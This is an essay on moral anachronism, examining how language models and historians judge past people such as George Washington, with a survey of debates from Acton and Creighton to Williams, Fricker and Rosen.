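# Moral anachronism: how language models judge historical people and events

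## What it means to judge the past by today's standards

Moral anachronism means applying a moral norm to a time when people did not hold it, without saying so or without a reason. It is one form of *presentism*, the habit of reading or judging the past through present-day ideas and values, which some historians call a fallacy and others defend. The problem has recently arisen with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them about history and many questions about history are moral. When asked whether a slaveholder, a conqueror or an old custom was wrong, a model may answer by today's norms, by the norms of the period, or by an unstated mixture of the two.

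### Four answers to one question

Suppose a pupil asks a language model, "Was it wrong for George Washington to own slaves?" According to *Journey to Emancipation*, a history from the museum at Mount Vernon, his Virginia estate, Washington became a slave owner at eleven, when he inherited ten people from his father, and he bought more than sixty others in the two decades before the Revolution. When he drew up his will in 1799, 317 enslaved people lived on the estate. He legally owned 123 of them, according to Mount Vernon's *Status of Slaves in Washington's Will*, and the will provided for their freedom. A model can get all these facts right and still answer the pupil in at least four different ways.

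It might say that Virginians of Washington's youth heard from church, law and schoolbooks that slavery was natural, and that his father and many of their neighbours owned slaves. This is a *period description*, a report of what people believed at the time, without the speaker's verdict. Strictly speaking, it doesn't answer the question, but a reader can easily take it for an excuse.

Or the model might say no, because a Virginia planter who owned slaves did what his society accepted. This is a *period-standard judgement*, a verdict that follows the norms of the place and time of the act. Somebody has to decide whose norms count, because people in the same place and time can hold different ones. Washington's aide John Laurens wrote in 1776 that Americans had sunk the Africans "below the Standard of Humanity", and the people Washington enslaved had their own views on slavery. *It was a Different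 Time*, by the philosophers Archer and Matheson, raises the same difficulty with a common defence of Winston Churchill. His conduct during the Bengal famine of 1943 fits the standards of his day only if those standards are taken from the English ruling class and not from the Bengalis.

A third answer is yes, because owning people is wrong and was wrong when Washington did it. Here the model gives a *present-standard judgement*, which applies the norms people hold today. This is not necessarily anachronistic. Someone who thinks all human beings have always had a right not to be property has a reason to apply that norm to 1760, and can say so. The judgement becomes anachronistic when a model applies the norm without saying so, as if Washington's neighbours had shared it and he had defied them.

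The last answer is "yes, but it was more than two hundred years ago and we should not be too hard on him." The speaker judges by the present standard but adds *leniency for age*, softening the verdict because the act is old, whatever people thought of it at the time. The similar plea that Washington could not have known better depends on what a planter could have learned in 1760, so a letter from an archive might disprove it. Leniency for age would still apply even if every one of his neighbours turned out to have condemned him.

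These examples are clear-cut. A real answer may describe the period, give a firm verdict by modern standards and then mention complicated legacies, leaving the reader to guess which part answers the question. Historians are also tempted to mix these. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)* (2023), a post on a historian's blog, gives the profession's usual remedy, which is for historians to be open about how they are judging rather than falsely claim not to judge.

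### The act, the man and the monument

People tend to ask the pupil's question together with four related ones: whether the act was wrong, whether Washington deserves reproach for it, whether he was a good man, and whether a city should keep his statue. The answer depends on which of these is being asked.

| | The act | Blame | Character | Honour today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period description | Most of his neighbours thought slavery natural | Abolitionists pressed him; few planters would have | Many admired him; the Black poet Phillis Wheatley praised him in verse in 1775 | No answer, since people living now must decide |
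| Period-standard judgement | Not wrong by the norms of a Virginia planter | None by those norms | A good man as planters understood one | He earned a monument by the standards of 1799 |
| Present-standard judgement | Wrong | Depends on what he knew and could have done | Gravely flawed, whatever his other merits | The wrong counts against it |
| The same, with leniency for age | Wrong, but long ago | Less than a living person would deserve | A great man with an old stain | Keep the statue; it all happened long ago |

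The distinction between wrongness and blame matters throughout this subject. Wrongness belongs to the act, while blame concerns whether the person who did it deserves reproach. Archer and Matheson give the example of an eighteenth-century teacher who hits his pupils and has no reasonable way of knowing that he shouldn't. Hitting them may be wrong, but the teacher may still have an excuse.

Such an excuse fully covers Washington as a boy of eleven. It also covers him fairly well as a young planter, since he may not have heard a philosophical criticism of slavery until his thirties, in a letter that his neighbour George Mason sent him in 1765. The excuse is weaker after that. In 1774 Washington chaired the county meeting that called the slave trade "wicked cruel and unnatural". By 1778, according to Mount Vernon's *Washington's Changing Views on Slavery*, he wanted to be rid of his slaves,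 at first for economic reasons. In 1786 he wrote privately that he wanted a plan for abolition. He kept silent in public, partly because he feared that the quarrel would break up the new country, and he kept his slaves until he died. Forty-seven people escaped from him over the years, and the biographer David O. Stewart (2026) notes that he recovered many of them. A model that gives one verdict on "Washington and slavery" ignores how his knowledge and options changed over more than fifty years.

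Judging a person's character means weighing the whole life, including both the will and the recaptured runaways, rather than any single act. Honouring that person is a separate matter because it is something living people do. Archer and Matheson point out that an excuse from blame does not show that we should go on celebrating someone, since a serious wrong may count against a statue even if the man was not at fault. They add that a national leader helps to shape the opinions of his time and so can plead ignorance less easily than an ordinary citizen. They have Churchill in mind, but the point extends fairly easily to a president.

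### Where a chat model gets its answer

A chat model's training has two broad stages. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation a little more likely. The text comes from many periods, but most of it is recent, and much of the text about the past is commentary from textbooks, museum pages, newspaper columns and arguments on internet forums. For every sentence that a Virginia planter wrote about slavery, the training text contains many more by people who know how slavery ended.

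From this material the model learns facts about old norms and stock ways of talking about them, such as the phrase "a man of his time". Historical writing can also recommend a standard for judging people. *Journey to Emancipation*, for example, says that Washington "is best considered in the context of his 18th-century culture". Learning to predict text does not by itself commit a model to any one view, however. After this first stage, it can continue a pro-slavery sermon about as readily as an abolitionist pamphlet.

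In the next stage, *post-training*, the developer trains the model to answer helpfully and within the developer's rules. People write sample answers, or people and other models compare several answers to the same question, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This stage produces much of a chat model's tone and its readiness to take sides.

Some developers publish rules for how their models should handle moral questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company's models should generally set out the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. One of its two examples is the question "Should slavery be legal?", to which the model should say clearly that slavery is wrong. The same section warns against judging other cultures too quickly. One answer it marks as faulty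 describes the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and then adds that modern courts should probably replace it.

The exception in these instructions covers slavery, but whether Washington deserves blame for owning slaves looks more like an ordinary contested question, on which the model should hold back. A model that follows the rules should therefore be firm about slaveholding but guarded about Washington himself, so some of the mixture in its answers may be intended. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this rule.

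Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules of this kind. Its *Claude's Constitution* states a general preference for cultivating good values and judgement over strict rules, so more depends on how the model judges each case. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Published rules are better evidence of what a developer wants than of what a model will say to the pupil.

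### Which standard, and how much understanding

When a language model judges the past, it matters which standard it uses and whether its answer shows a grasp of *moral change* or only repeats the *current consensus*. Moral change is a shift over time in what a society condemns or accepts, whether or not the shift counts as progress. The current consensus is the moral view now most widely held in the population or text the model was trained to match.

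A model can describe a past norm accurately and still judge by a different one, so a model that condemns Washington by today's norms has not necessarily misunderstood the norms of his time. For example, it might explain in detail how planters justified slavery and then conclude that they were wrong.

The opposite confusion is also possible. The claim that "everybody accepted slavery in those days" misdescribes the period, though it sounds like historical sympathy and supports a lenient verdict by period standards. Mason, Laurens and the freeholders of Fairfax County had put objections to slavery or the slave trade in writing by 1776. In 1782 Virginia made it easier for owners to free their slaves, and the state's free Black population rose from about 3,000 in 1780 to more than 20,000 in 1800. A model with some grasp of moral change would treat the Virginia of 1750 and the Virginia of 1790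 differently, and could identify whose views changed first and why.

The Washington question alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned how opinion on slavery changed from one that only repeats present-day opinion, because both will answer that slavery was wrong. Telling them apart requires questions designed for that purpose.

Researchers can also change the role they give a model or the text it learns from. A *period persona* is an instruction to a present-day model to answer as a person of a stated past time, such as a Virginia planter in 1786. OpenAI's rules leave room for this, since they tell a model not to impose an objective point of view on role-play. But the model playing the planter has still been trained on two more centuries of argument about planters. A *historically bounded model* has learned only from text written before a stated date. If its training text really stops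 in 1800, it cannot repeat today's consensus, because the text does not contain it.

### Where the choice matters

In a history lesson, the right answer depends on the teacher's aim. If pupils are meant to work out how people who spoke constantly of liberty could own slaves, an answer that opens with a modern verdict may keep them from exploring the question. But an answer that only describes the planters' beliefs can leave pupils with the false impression that everyone else agreed.

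Disputes over monuments put more weight on character and honour. An essay from the American Historical Association describes how students who want the names of Jefferson, Woodrow Wilson or Cecil Rhodes taken off their buildings are told they are judging the past by the present. A current dispute in Philadelphia concerns the site of the house where George Washington lived as president. According to PhillyVoice's *Trump administration may hang new panels at President's House, federal court says* (2026), the federal government removed panels about the nine people he enslaved in the city from the site in January 2026, and on July 3 won permission to install new ones, which the city is contesting.

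The appeals court ruled in June that the city had no right to control property it does not own, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court says Trump administration can replace slavery exhibits* (2026). The judges also said that the new panels "acknowledge the evil of slavery", but historians and campaigners complained that the texts tone down Washington's part in it. Agreement that slavery was evil did not settle what a panel should say about Washington. A curator who asked a chat model to draft a panel would get an answer to that question, probably without a note on the standard behind it.

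The choice of standard is hardest to see when a scholar uses a model to label old documents. Suppose a model must sort several thousand eighteenth-century letters by whether they defend slavery, criticise it or take no side. In one of them, from 1786, Washington hopes that Virginia's legislature will end slavery "by slow, sure, & imperceptible degrees". The letter is timid by today's norms, perhaps even a defence of delay, and a model might label it neutral. Among Virginia planters of the 1780s, however, it belonged with the critics. If the scholar counts the labels by year to find out when opinion turned, a model that applies present standards will date the turn too late, and the chart won't show why.

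## How historians have argued over moral judgement of the past

Historians have long disagreed about whether judging the past morally is part of their job. Some think a historian who won't call a crime a crime has failed at the job. Hardly anyone on either side defends slavery or burning people at the stake. They differ over who can be blamed, how far the period people lived in excuses them, and whether historians are in a position to judge.

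### Acton, Creighton and the popes

The best-known exchange began in 1887, when Lord Acton, a liberal Catholic historian, wrote a critical review of Mandell Creighton's two volumes on the Renaissance papacy. Creighton was an Anglican clergyman who edited the journal that was to print the review. The letters that followed, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, centred on the Inquisition.

Acton objected that Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. He replied that, from Innocent III onwards, they had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and had done their best to kill anyone who resisted it. He also rejected Creighton's principle that people in authority should not be "snubbed or sneezed at from our pinnacle of conscious rectitude". Acton wrote that any presumption should be against the powerful, because historians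 have to make up for the fact that no court tried them. His remark that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" comes from this passage.

Acton also considered the plea of date, the excuse that a person lived in an earlier time, and gave it a little weight in a few cases. He thought it excused only someone who could not have known right from wrong, which could scarcely be true of anyone at the centre of Christendom in 1500, since he took Christianity to be mainly a system of ethics that had changed little between St John and Queen Victoria. He believed he was holding popes to a code that popes preached, which would mean that he too was judging them by the standards of their own time, although people often remember him for judging the past by the present.

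That depends on whether the code really had stayed the same, and his own notes give reason to doubt it. In the list of maxims he sent with the letter, he told historians to judge things by whether they promote the authority of conscience, but a few lines later he conceded that the notion of conscience was scarcely older than 1700.

Acton's test case was Charles Borromeo, a papal minister whom the Church later made a saint. At the Pope's urging, an Italian government had put a price on the heads of some fugitives, presumably Protestants, and when nobody claimed the reward, Borromeo wrote that the Holy Father was getting impatient. Acton considered what usually softens a verdict, including the lapse of time, high office and the reverence of good people, and left little doubt that he thought "assassin" the right word. Another of his maxims was that "the final judgment depends on the worst action".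 Under that rule, a historian does not need to weigh a whole life, and the questions of the act, the man and the monument all have the same answer.

Creighton's reply was friendly and less definite. He wrote that he agreed with Acton's principles but would allow more for circumstances. He thought wrongdoing for the sake of an institution was still wrong, though it troubled the conscience less than a crime for private gain. He noted that England had once hanged people for stealing sheep, and that Victorians still thought sheep-stealing a crime but believed milder punishments prevented it better. Similarly, he argued, men who sincerely thought heresy a crime had perhaps made an intellectual mistake rather than a moral one.

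Creighton also doubted that modern tolerance, on which Acton based his judgements, was a virtue. He suspected it existed only because no party was strong enough to persecute the others. If he was right, a Victorian who condemned Innocent III had no better morals than the Pope and merely lived under a different balance of power. The same doubt applies to any judge who treats the current consensus as moral knowledge.

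Creighton gave way on one pope, Sixtus IV. He had treated Sixtus's approval of the Spanish Inquisition as routine, since refusing would have needed a new principle, but he now wrote of Sixtus, "I think he knew better." Creighton and Acton both accepted that it matters what a person knew, and much of their quarrel was about how much the popes had known.

Acton made his demand general in 1895, in the Cambridge inaugural lecture he published as *A Lecture on the Study of History*. He urged his audience to "try others by the final maxim that governs your own lives", but admitted that the weight of opinion was against him, and it remained so. After Acton died, Henry Charles Lea, who had written a long history of the Inquisition, argued in his presidential address to the American Historical Association that historians should give the facts and leave out the moralising.

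### Explaining without sentencing

A fuller answer came from another Cambridge historian, Herbert Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*. The Whigs were the English party that stood for Parliament against the Crown. Butterfield used "Whig history" to mean the habit of siding with Protestants and Whigs and describing the past as progress towards the liberties of one's own day. He thought historians who wrote this way especially liked to indulge in moral verdicts. He argued that such a historian sets himself up as a judge, although his methods leave him "fitted only" to be a detective.

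One of Butterfield's examples compares Mary Tudor, who persecuted Protestants in England, with Catherine de' Medici, who sought toleration for them in France. One could condemn Mary and praise Catherine, or equally say that Mary was sincere and Catherine didn't much care about religion. Documents can show what each queen did and much of why she did it, but Butterfield thought they could not show how much moral credit either deserved.

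Butterfield did not deny that persecution is wrong, and perhaps was wrong in every age. He objected when historians moved from condemning the act to condemning a person. He agreed with Acton that "the spirit of the age" doesn't cancel anyone's responsibility. Explaining a deed does not establish a person's guilt or innocence. But he could not accept Acton's rule of being severe in doubtful cases, which he paraphrased as "better be unjust to dead men than give currency to loose ideas".

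Butterfield's own line between description and judgement is difficult to hold. He allowed historians to report that Napoleon lied, that Pope Alexander VI poisoned people, and that a particular man was a coward or a fanatic. These descriptions are also reproaches, and a writer who chooses "lied" over "misled" has already started to judge. David Armitage (2023) notes in *In Defense of Presentism* that Butterfield, who had attacked whiggish history, went on to write whiggish books of his own about England and the history of science.

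The French medievalist Marc Bloch took a similar position in *The Historian's Craft*, which he wrote during the German occupation. Bloch wrote that scholars and judges both owe loyalty to the facts, but a judge must then pass sentence, while a scholar's work ends with the explanation. He was tired of Robespierre's admirers and enemies and wanted someone to tell him simply who Robespierre had been. He also distrusted historians who treat the preferences of one party or generation as absolute standards. His reticence is hard to attribute to moral indifference, since he joined the Resistance and was shot by the Gestapo in 1944.

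### Blaming people and blaming societies

Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, suspected that the refusal to judge often rests on an unstated theory about how history works. In *Historical Inevitability* (1954) he attacked the view that impersonal forces such as classes, nations or the spirit of an age drive events. If they do, individuals have no real choice, and it makes no sense to blame Napoleon or to claim that he could have followed another policy. Berlin thought hardly anybody could talk about people this way for long, because the ordinary language we use to describe their actions is full of praise and blame.

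Many philosophers reject Berlin's starting point. They hold that a person can be responsible for a choice even if earlier causes fixed it, so a historian could explain Napoleon completely and still blame him. Berlin's argument also does little to refute Butterfield, who never denied that Napoleon was responsible, but thought historians had no means of measuring his responsibility.

E. H. Carr, a historian of Soviet Russia, replied to Berlin in *What Is History?* (1961), arguing that historians should not judge individual slave-owners but could condemn a slave-owning society. Carr worried that blaming individual villains excuses everyone else. He thought Germans after the war were happy to hear about Hitler's personal wickedness because it spared them a judgement on the society that had produced him. The problem of standards remains, however, because Carr also held that we understand the past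 "only through the eyes of the present", in words that Armitage quotes, and a verdict on a whole society must also be made from the present.

Unlike Carr, Donald Bloxham (2020) holds individuals responsible for their acts in *History and Morality*. He argues, against majority opinion in his profession, that historians may judge the past and often cannot avoid it. His case rests partly on what "context" means. According to Bennett Gilbert's review, *The Same World for All of Us*, Bloxham treats the context of an act as one of its causes. Culture helps explain why a person acted in a certain way, but the person still acted, so historians should hold the person responsible, not the culture.

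Bloxham also asks how strange works of history would look without any tacit judgements. He has mostly researched the Holocaust, which is hard to imagine describing in wholly neutral words. He would rather historians think consistently about the judgements they make anyway. He gives them two duties towards the past, to take historical actors on their own terms and to portray the impact of what those actors did. Creighton had done the first fairly well, but Acton's complaint about the missing torture chamber concerned the second.

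### Four faults with one name

Historians often accuse one another of "presentism" without saying which fault they mean. The word first appeared in English in 1916, according to Armitage, and became common only after the Second World War. David Hackett Fischer's *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) lists it as a specific error of reasoning, also called *nunc pro tunc* (Latin for "now for then"), and takes Whig history as the classic case. Armitage counts at least five meanings among historians but doesn't list moral verdicts as a separate one. Four faults need to be distinguished here.

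People sometimes use "presentism" to mean choosing a historical topic for its present relevance. Naomi Oreskes, for example, has studied how the tobacco industry and climate-change deniers misused science, and is open about her reasons. The danger is that historians will neglect everything remote from current politics. But a historian's reason for asking a question doesn't determine the answer, and someone who studies slavery because of this year's news may still describe the planters accurately.

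A different complaint is about historians who read the past as leading up to the present. This was the main target of both Butterfield and Fischer. Such histories leave out the people who lost and make the winners seem to have been aiming at results they never imagined. Historians can do this without condemning anyone, since Whig historians praised at least as readily as they condemned.

Writers can also misread old concepts by giving a word or a practice the meaning it would have today. Using modern knowledge is different. Armitage gives the example of bubonic plague, which historians may reasonably study with genetic evidence that no one who lived through an outbreak could have understood.

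Only the last fault, passing moral verdicts by present norms, can amount to moral anachronism. It doesn't depend on the others, since a historian can understand an old practice perfectly and still condemn it. But misreading a concept can spoil a verdict, because it changes what the accused seems to have done. Creighton's heretics are an example. Most modern readers take heresy to mean an unpopular religious opinion, so Innocent III appears to have persecuted people for their opinions. According to Creighton, the Pope's contemporaries thought heresy threatened society itself. If we read the word as they did, the persecution may still look monstrous, but the charge against the Pope becomes that he persecuted people who were thought to threaten society.

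### The quarrel of 2022

In 2002 Lynn Hunt, a historian of the French Revolution and then president of the American Historical Association, published a short column called "Against Presentism". She complained that students and scholars were increasingly focusing on the twentieth century, and that reading the past through present concerns usually leaves us feeling morally superior. Her examples were the findings that the Greeks had slaves, that David Hume was a racist, and that European women supported empire. She wanted historians to question their "temporal superiority", the assumption that later people see further, but she did not call such findings irrelevant or argue for relativism.

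Her best illustration comes from her own classroom, where students reading Hegel seize on his racist remarks about Africa. They then notice that they are looking down on him by relying on his own idea that truth emerges as history advances, which favours whoever comes last. People in the future will have the same advantage over the students.

Twenty years later her successor James Sweet, a historian of Africa and the African diaspora, returned to the theme in *Perspectives on History* (2022), the association's magazine. He wrote that too much new history "ignores the values and mores of people in their own times". To show the drift towards recent periods, he noted that between 2003 and 2013 the number of doctorates on topics after 1800 rose by 18 per cent, while those on earlier topics fell by 4 per cent. Most of his examples came from outside the universities. He criticised *The 1619 Project*,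 the *New York Times* series that puts slavery at the centre of American history. He also criticised a guide at Elmina Castle in Ghana who gave a tour designed for African Americans, although fewer than one in a hundred of the captives who passed through Elmina reached North America. He was equally critical of two conservative Supreme Court justices for selecting the history that suited their rulings on guns and abortion.

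*All history is presentism* (Crooked Timber, 2022) called the column a "more or less routine denunciation". Amid the reaction to the column, however, the association temporarily suspended its Twitter account and some critics called on Sweet to resign, according to the Stanford Humanities Center. Two days after the column appeared, Sweet apologised for the harm it had done, and especially for seeming to suggest that questions arising from grief and memory matter less than those of the powerful. He did not withdraw his complaint about method. *James Sweet Shouldn't Have Apologized for the Truth*, an opinion piece from History News Network, opposed the apology.

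Priya Satia, a historian at Stanford, wrote one of the replies that the American Historical Association invited. She pointed out that Sweet accused his profession of ignoring past values without naming any historian who had done so. His examples included *The 1619 Project*, which is journalism, and the justices' use of history, which professional historians had filed briefs against. Her criticism is fair, since this evidence doesn't support his charge against scholars. But most of the quarrel was about which topics historians choose and whose politics they serve. Neither Sweet nor Satia settled whether a historian who has understood a slaveholder may then condemn him.

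Armitage's defence of presentism also allows moral verdicts without giving a rule for reaching them. He argues that we can know the past only through what survives of it now, and that historians should be frank about the present concerns behind their questions. He wants them to consider the ethical questions that the past raises for living people. He also says that reconstructing how the perpetrators of a massacre reasoned does not mean approving of it.

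### Whose standards were the standards of the time?

A period has more than one set of moral standards, but people usually excuse a slaveholder by saying he lived by the standards of his time. In the same reply Satia argued that the past looks more foreign than it was if we listen only to its powerful people, because those with less power sometimes held values closer to ours. Indian rebels in 1857 wrote of their fury at the daily humiliations of British racism, so a historian who calls a British official of that year a racist is repeating a charge that people made at the time.

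The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q in *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism?* (2023), says that slavery was never generally accepted at any time in modern history. In his account, even John Locke, who was an enslaver, used anti-slavery language against those who wanted absolute monarchy over white Britons, and the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards defended slavery only because others were condemning it. Quiggin adds that hardly any record survives of what enslaved people thought, but that they revolted whenever they had the chance.

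This shows that slavery was in dispute and that educated owners could know it. Acceptance could still have been general, since a practice can have critics and keep the support of most free people. But whether it was general depends on who is counted. The 1790 census recorded about two in five Virginians as slaves, and few people who appeal to the standards of Virginia have them in mind. M Caswell, a reader of Quiggin's post, pointed out that if critics of slavery belonged to the period, one can condemn it by a standard of the period, without presentism.

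The common reply is that a minority view does not show what an ordinary person could be expected to see. Chris Bertram, a philosopher, made it under the same post. Like Archer and Matheson he took the beating of children as his example, and he asked for a milder judgement on people who merely followed prevailing opinion. (Philosophers disagree about how much ignorance of this kind excuses.)

John Quiggin's *Presentism and veganism* (2023) largely accepts this. It exempts ordinary Confederate soldiers, who fought for a cause that everybody around them called right. Quiggin also finds most judgements hard to make for the period before about 1600, which covers nearly all the popes Acton judged. He does not exempt Jefferson or Locke, because others had made them aware of the evil they profited from. He applies the same rule to himself. He eats meat, has heard the vegans' arguments and rejects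 them, and accepts that if they are right, people in the future may condemn him as freely as vegans do now.

Readers of that post also considered judging people by the best standard available in their day, a compromise that seems fair because nobody can follow a standard unavailable to them. One commenter asked how anyone would pick the best standard. Slaveholders and abolitionists both had standards, and choosing between them requires a moral view of one's own. Using the majority's standard avoids this only if one has already decided who counts as part of the majority.

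### What each side would accept as a good answer

Suppose these historians had to mark answers to the pupil's question about Washington and his slaves. Acton would look first for the private letters, since he advised historians to "let a man criminate himself". From Washington's 1786 letter about abolition, he would probably conclude that Washington knew slavery was wrong. He would mark down any answer that used the presidency as an excuse, and under his rule about the worst action, even the will would not help much. Creighton would agree that slaveholding was wrong, but would want the answer to admit degrees of guilt. He would give some weight to Washington's fear of breaking up the new country and to the difference between the young planter and the old general.

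Butterfield and Bloch would ask for a fuller explanation than either. For them, a good answer would explain to the pupil how the same man could hope for abolition and send people after runaways. They would cut any closing sentence that called him a villain or excused him as a man of his time.

Carr would accept an answer that firmly condemned slaveholding Virginia without judging Washington's conscience. Bloxham could object that Washington himself chose to buy more slaves. Berlin would ask what else Washington could have done, since blame makes sense only if he had a choice. Quiggin would describe Washington in the same words as an enslaver alive today, but credits him for freeing slaves in his will, which most of the slaveholders who signed the Declaration of Independence failed to do.

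Hunt could accept a harsh judgement as long as it didn't flatter the person making it. Sweet would look for the values of Washington's world, and Satia would check whether these included the values of the people Washington owned.

Butterfield wanted historians to make no moral judgements and Bloxham wants them to make more, but they would find it easier to agree on what makes a language model's answer bad. Butterfield compared the historian to a witness in court and warned against experts who slip their opinions into their evidence. Bloxham likewise objects to verdicts that nobody has acknowledged or thought through.

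## Whether distance in time changes wrongness or only blame

Most of the historians in this dispute assumed that keeping slaves was always wrong, and argued about what to say about the people who did it. Philosophers have questioned that assumption. If moral standards themselves change with time, an eighteenth-century planter may have done nothing wrong by keeping slaves. If only the excuses change, he did wrong but may deserve little blame.

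### Three readings of "it was a different time"

People who want to keep a statue of Winston Churchill often say that he lived in a different time. Archer and Matheson find three possible arguments in that phrase. They assume that the people who use it are sincere and don't deny what Churchill did, including his order during the Bengal famine that India go on exporting food. The first argument is Temporal Moral Relativism:

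1. An act is wrong only if it broke the moral standards that were dominant at the time.
2. Churchill's treatment of India did not break the dominant standards of his time.
3. So what he did was not wrong.

The second premise is doubtful even if we count only the English ruling class. The Viceroy of India called Churchill's attitude to the famine "negligent, hostile and contemptuous", and the British minister responsible for India saw little difference between Churchill's outlook and Hitler's.

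Archer and Matheson set that dispute aside because they think the first premise has more serious problems. Anyone who accepts it cannot condemn slave owners or torturers whose societies approved of them, or praise people who fought for women's rights before most of their neighbours agreed. The premise also undermines the complaint its supporters usually make, that judging Churchill by today's morals is unfair. That complaint is itself a moral claim, so by their own theory it is true only if today's dominant morality supports it. But many of them believe that today's dominant morality opposes their views, and if they are right, judging Churchill by it is fair.

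A relativist could reply that it is unfair to blame Churchill for failing to do more than his own time required. Archer and Matheson answer that this is already a different argument, which they call Blame Relativism:

1. A person does not deserve blame for a wrong act if he had no reasonable way of knowing that it was wrong.
2. What he could reasonably know depends on the moral thinking around him.
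3. In Churchill's circle, that thinking approved of what he did.
4. So he does not deserve blame, although he acted wrongly.

The name is a little misleading, because the rule in the first premise is the same for every period and only the circumstances change. Bierson (2020) compares the case to surgery in *Judgment, Condemnation, and Historical Context*. We would blame a surgeon today who didn't sterilise his instruments between amputations, but not a seventeenth-century surgeon, who did not know about germs.

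This argument is much closer to what Churchill's defenders say. The historian Andrew Roberts accepts that Churchill was a racist and rejects moral relativism, but thinks it unjust to hold against him what almost everybody then believed. The argument still gives no reason to keep the statue, and Archer and Matheson think it also leaves out half the debate, because Churchill's admirers weigh the war against the famine and an argument about excuses deals only with the famine.

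Their own proposal, Ideals Relativism, is about admiration. An ideal here is a model of how to fill a role extremely well. A society that values discipline has a different ideal of a teacher from one that values creativity, and Archer and Matheson mean that the ideal itself differs, not just people's opinions of it. Some wrongs are compatible with an ideal and others are not. Someone who rescues people from a burning building can be a hero and a petty tax cheat, but a campaigner for economic justice probably can't cheat on her taxes and keep our admiration. Applied to Churchill, the argument runs:

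1. We can fittingly admire a person who embodied an ideal of his own society, if that ideal is close enough to ours.
2. Churchill embodied the British ideal of a heroic leader in the 1940s, which was compatible with disregard for the lives of colonial subjects.
3. That ideal is close enough to today's.
4. So we can fittingly admire him today.

Archer and Matheson defend this as the best reading of the excuse. It allows for weighing good against bad, and it still treats causing a famine as being as wrong in 1943 as it would be now. But they reject its conclusion about Churchill because they think the two ideals are too far apart. They also warn that the second premise needs historical evidence. Popularity is weak evidence, since many people admired Hitler and Stalin.

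Archer and Matheson don't say how to measure "close enough", and the phrase makes admiration depend partly on when the judge lives. They accept that Churchill could have been admirable in 1980s Britain but no longer be so in the 2020s. The third premise therefore relies on today's standards, which a defender may have hoped to keep out of the discussion.

### Williams and the samurai

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some societies are too remote for most moral judgements, but he did not mean that their values were right for them. He had already pointed out that a common form of relativism refutes itself, because it claims that "right" only ever means "right for a given society" and then concludes that judging other societies is wrong in a non-relative sense.

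Williams's own view, the relativism of distance, depends on whether people could actually adopt the other society's morality. If they could do so without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality, the confrontation between the two moralities is "real", and each side can judge the other. Otherwise it is only "notional". Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so Williams saw no point in calling their conduct good or bad. He compared doing so to imagining oneself as Kant at the court of King Arthur. He did allow people to call a remote society unjust, partly because they can do so without asking whether anyone was to blame.

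Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that this test draws the line between societies we can and can't judge in the wrong place. Williams wanted all present-day societies to be open to judgement, but a group of Western liberals could not sincerely live by the morals of a Yemeni village. Nor could we live as the Victorians did, though Williams never claimed that we can't judge them. We would have to deny women the moral status behind the right to vote and feel ashamed to show our ankles. Taken strictly, the test rules out judging almost any past society, however recent.

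Fricker also asks why the possibility of conversion should matter. Williams himself said that people horrified by another culture's human sacrifices have not misunderstood the practice, because they can see that someone is deliberately killing a captive. She sees no reason why this should be less true when the killing happened long ago.

In *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, Gray (2024) defends Williams against these criticisms by reinterpreting what he meant by an "outlook". Even if this defence succeeds, Williams has only given a reason not to judge remote societies, which doesn't show that what they did was right.

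Fricker suspects that Williams was really uneasy about blame, and thinks he had reason to be. She proposes that we should not blame people whose place in history or culture left them unable to form the relevant moral thought. Her example is a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who canes boys without cruelty or self-deception, because nearly everybody regards caning as part of good discipline. She thinks the caning is wrong but doesn't blame him. She would blame a colleague who had come to see caning as brutal and carried on, though perhaps only a little, or not at all, if he was afraid of losing his job.

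Fricker also considers a schoolmaster who complacently carries on caning while critics of the practice are becoming easy to hear. For him she suggests "moral-epistemic disappointment", which means criticising him for a failure of moral imagination without going as far as blame. She admits that the boundaries are vague. If one boy protests that the master has no right to beat him, is that enough to make the thought available to the master, or would it take five boys, or ten? She doubts that there is a general answer, and says that philosophers have to leave the question to historians.

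The number of years matters much less to her than what people could think at the time. She is willing to blame Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn put to death, because many people in Tudor England could see that it was wrong to kill a wife for disappointing her husband.

### The slaveholder who could not have known

The best-known argument for excusing people of the past comes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) begins with a walker who strays onto private land. The walker is trespassing, but he deserves blame only if his ignorance is his own fault. It is his fault if he ignored clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and missed them, even though he could have checked the property records beforehand. Rosen thinks the same rule covers ignorance of moral principles.

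Rosen applies it to a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells people captured in battle or unable to pay their debts, and separates families when it suits him. Everyone there agrees that being a slave is terrible, just as illness is, but it has never occurred to anyone that owning slaves is wrong. The lord is as thoughtful as one could expect, and only a moral genius would see what he has missed. Rosen concludes that the lord acts wrongly but is not to blame, so we may be angry at history or human nature but not at him.

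Rosen argues that remoteness alone doesn't explain this reaction, because he would say the same about a society of this kind discovered today. He also gives the example of an American father in 1952 who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters, and who has never met anyone he takes seriously who disagrees.

Fricker agrees with Rosen that blameless ignorance excuses wrongdoing, but thinks he finds such ignorance far too often. Rosen would excuse President Truman for bombing Hiroshima, supposing that it was wrong, if Truman had first considered scrupulously whether it was right. Fricker excuses people only when their time or culture prevented them from knowing that an act was wrong, so careful thought alone is not enough.

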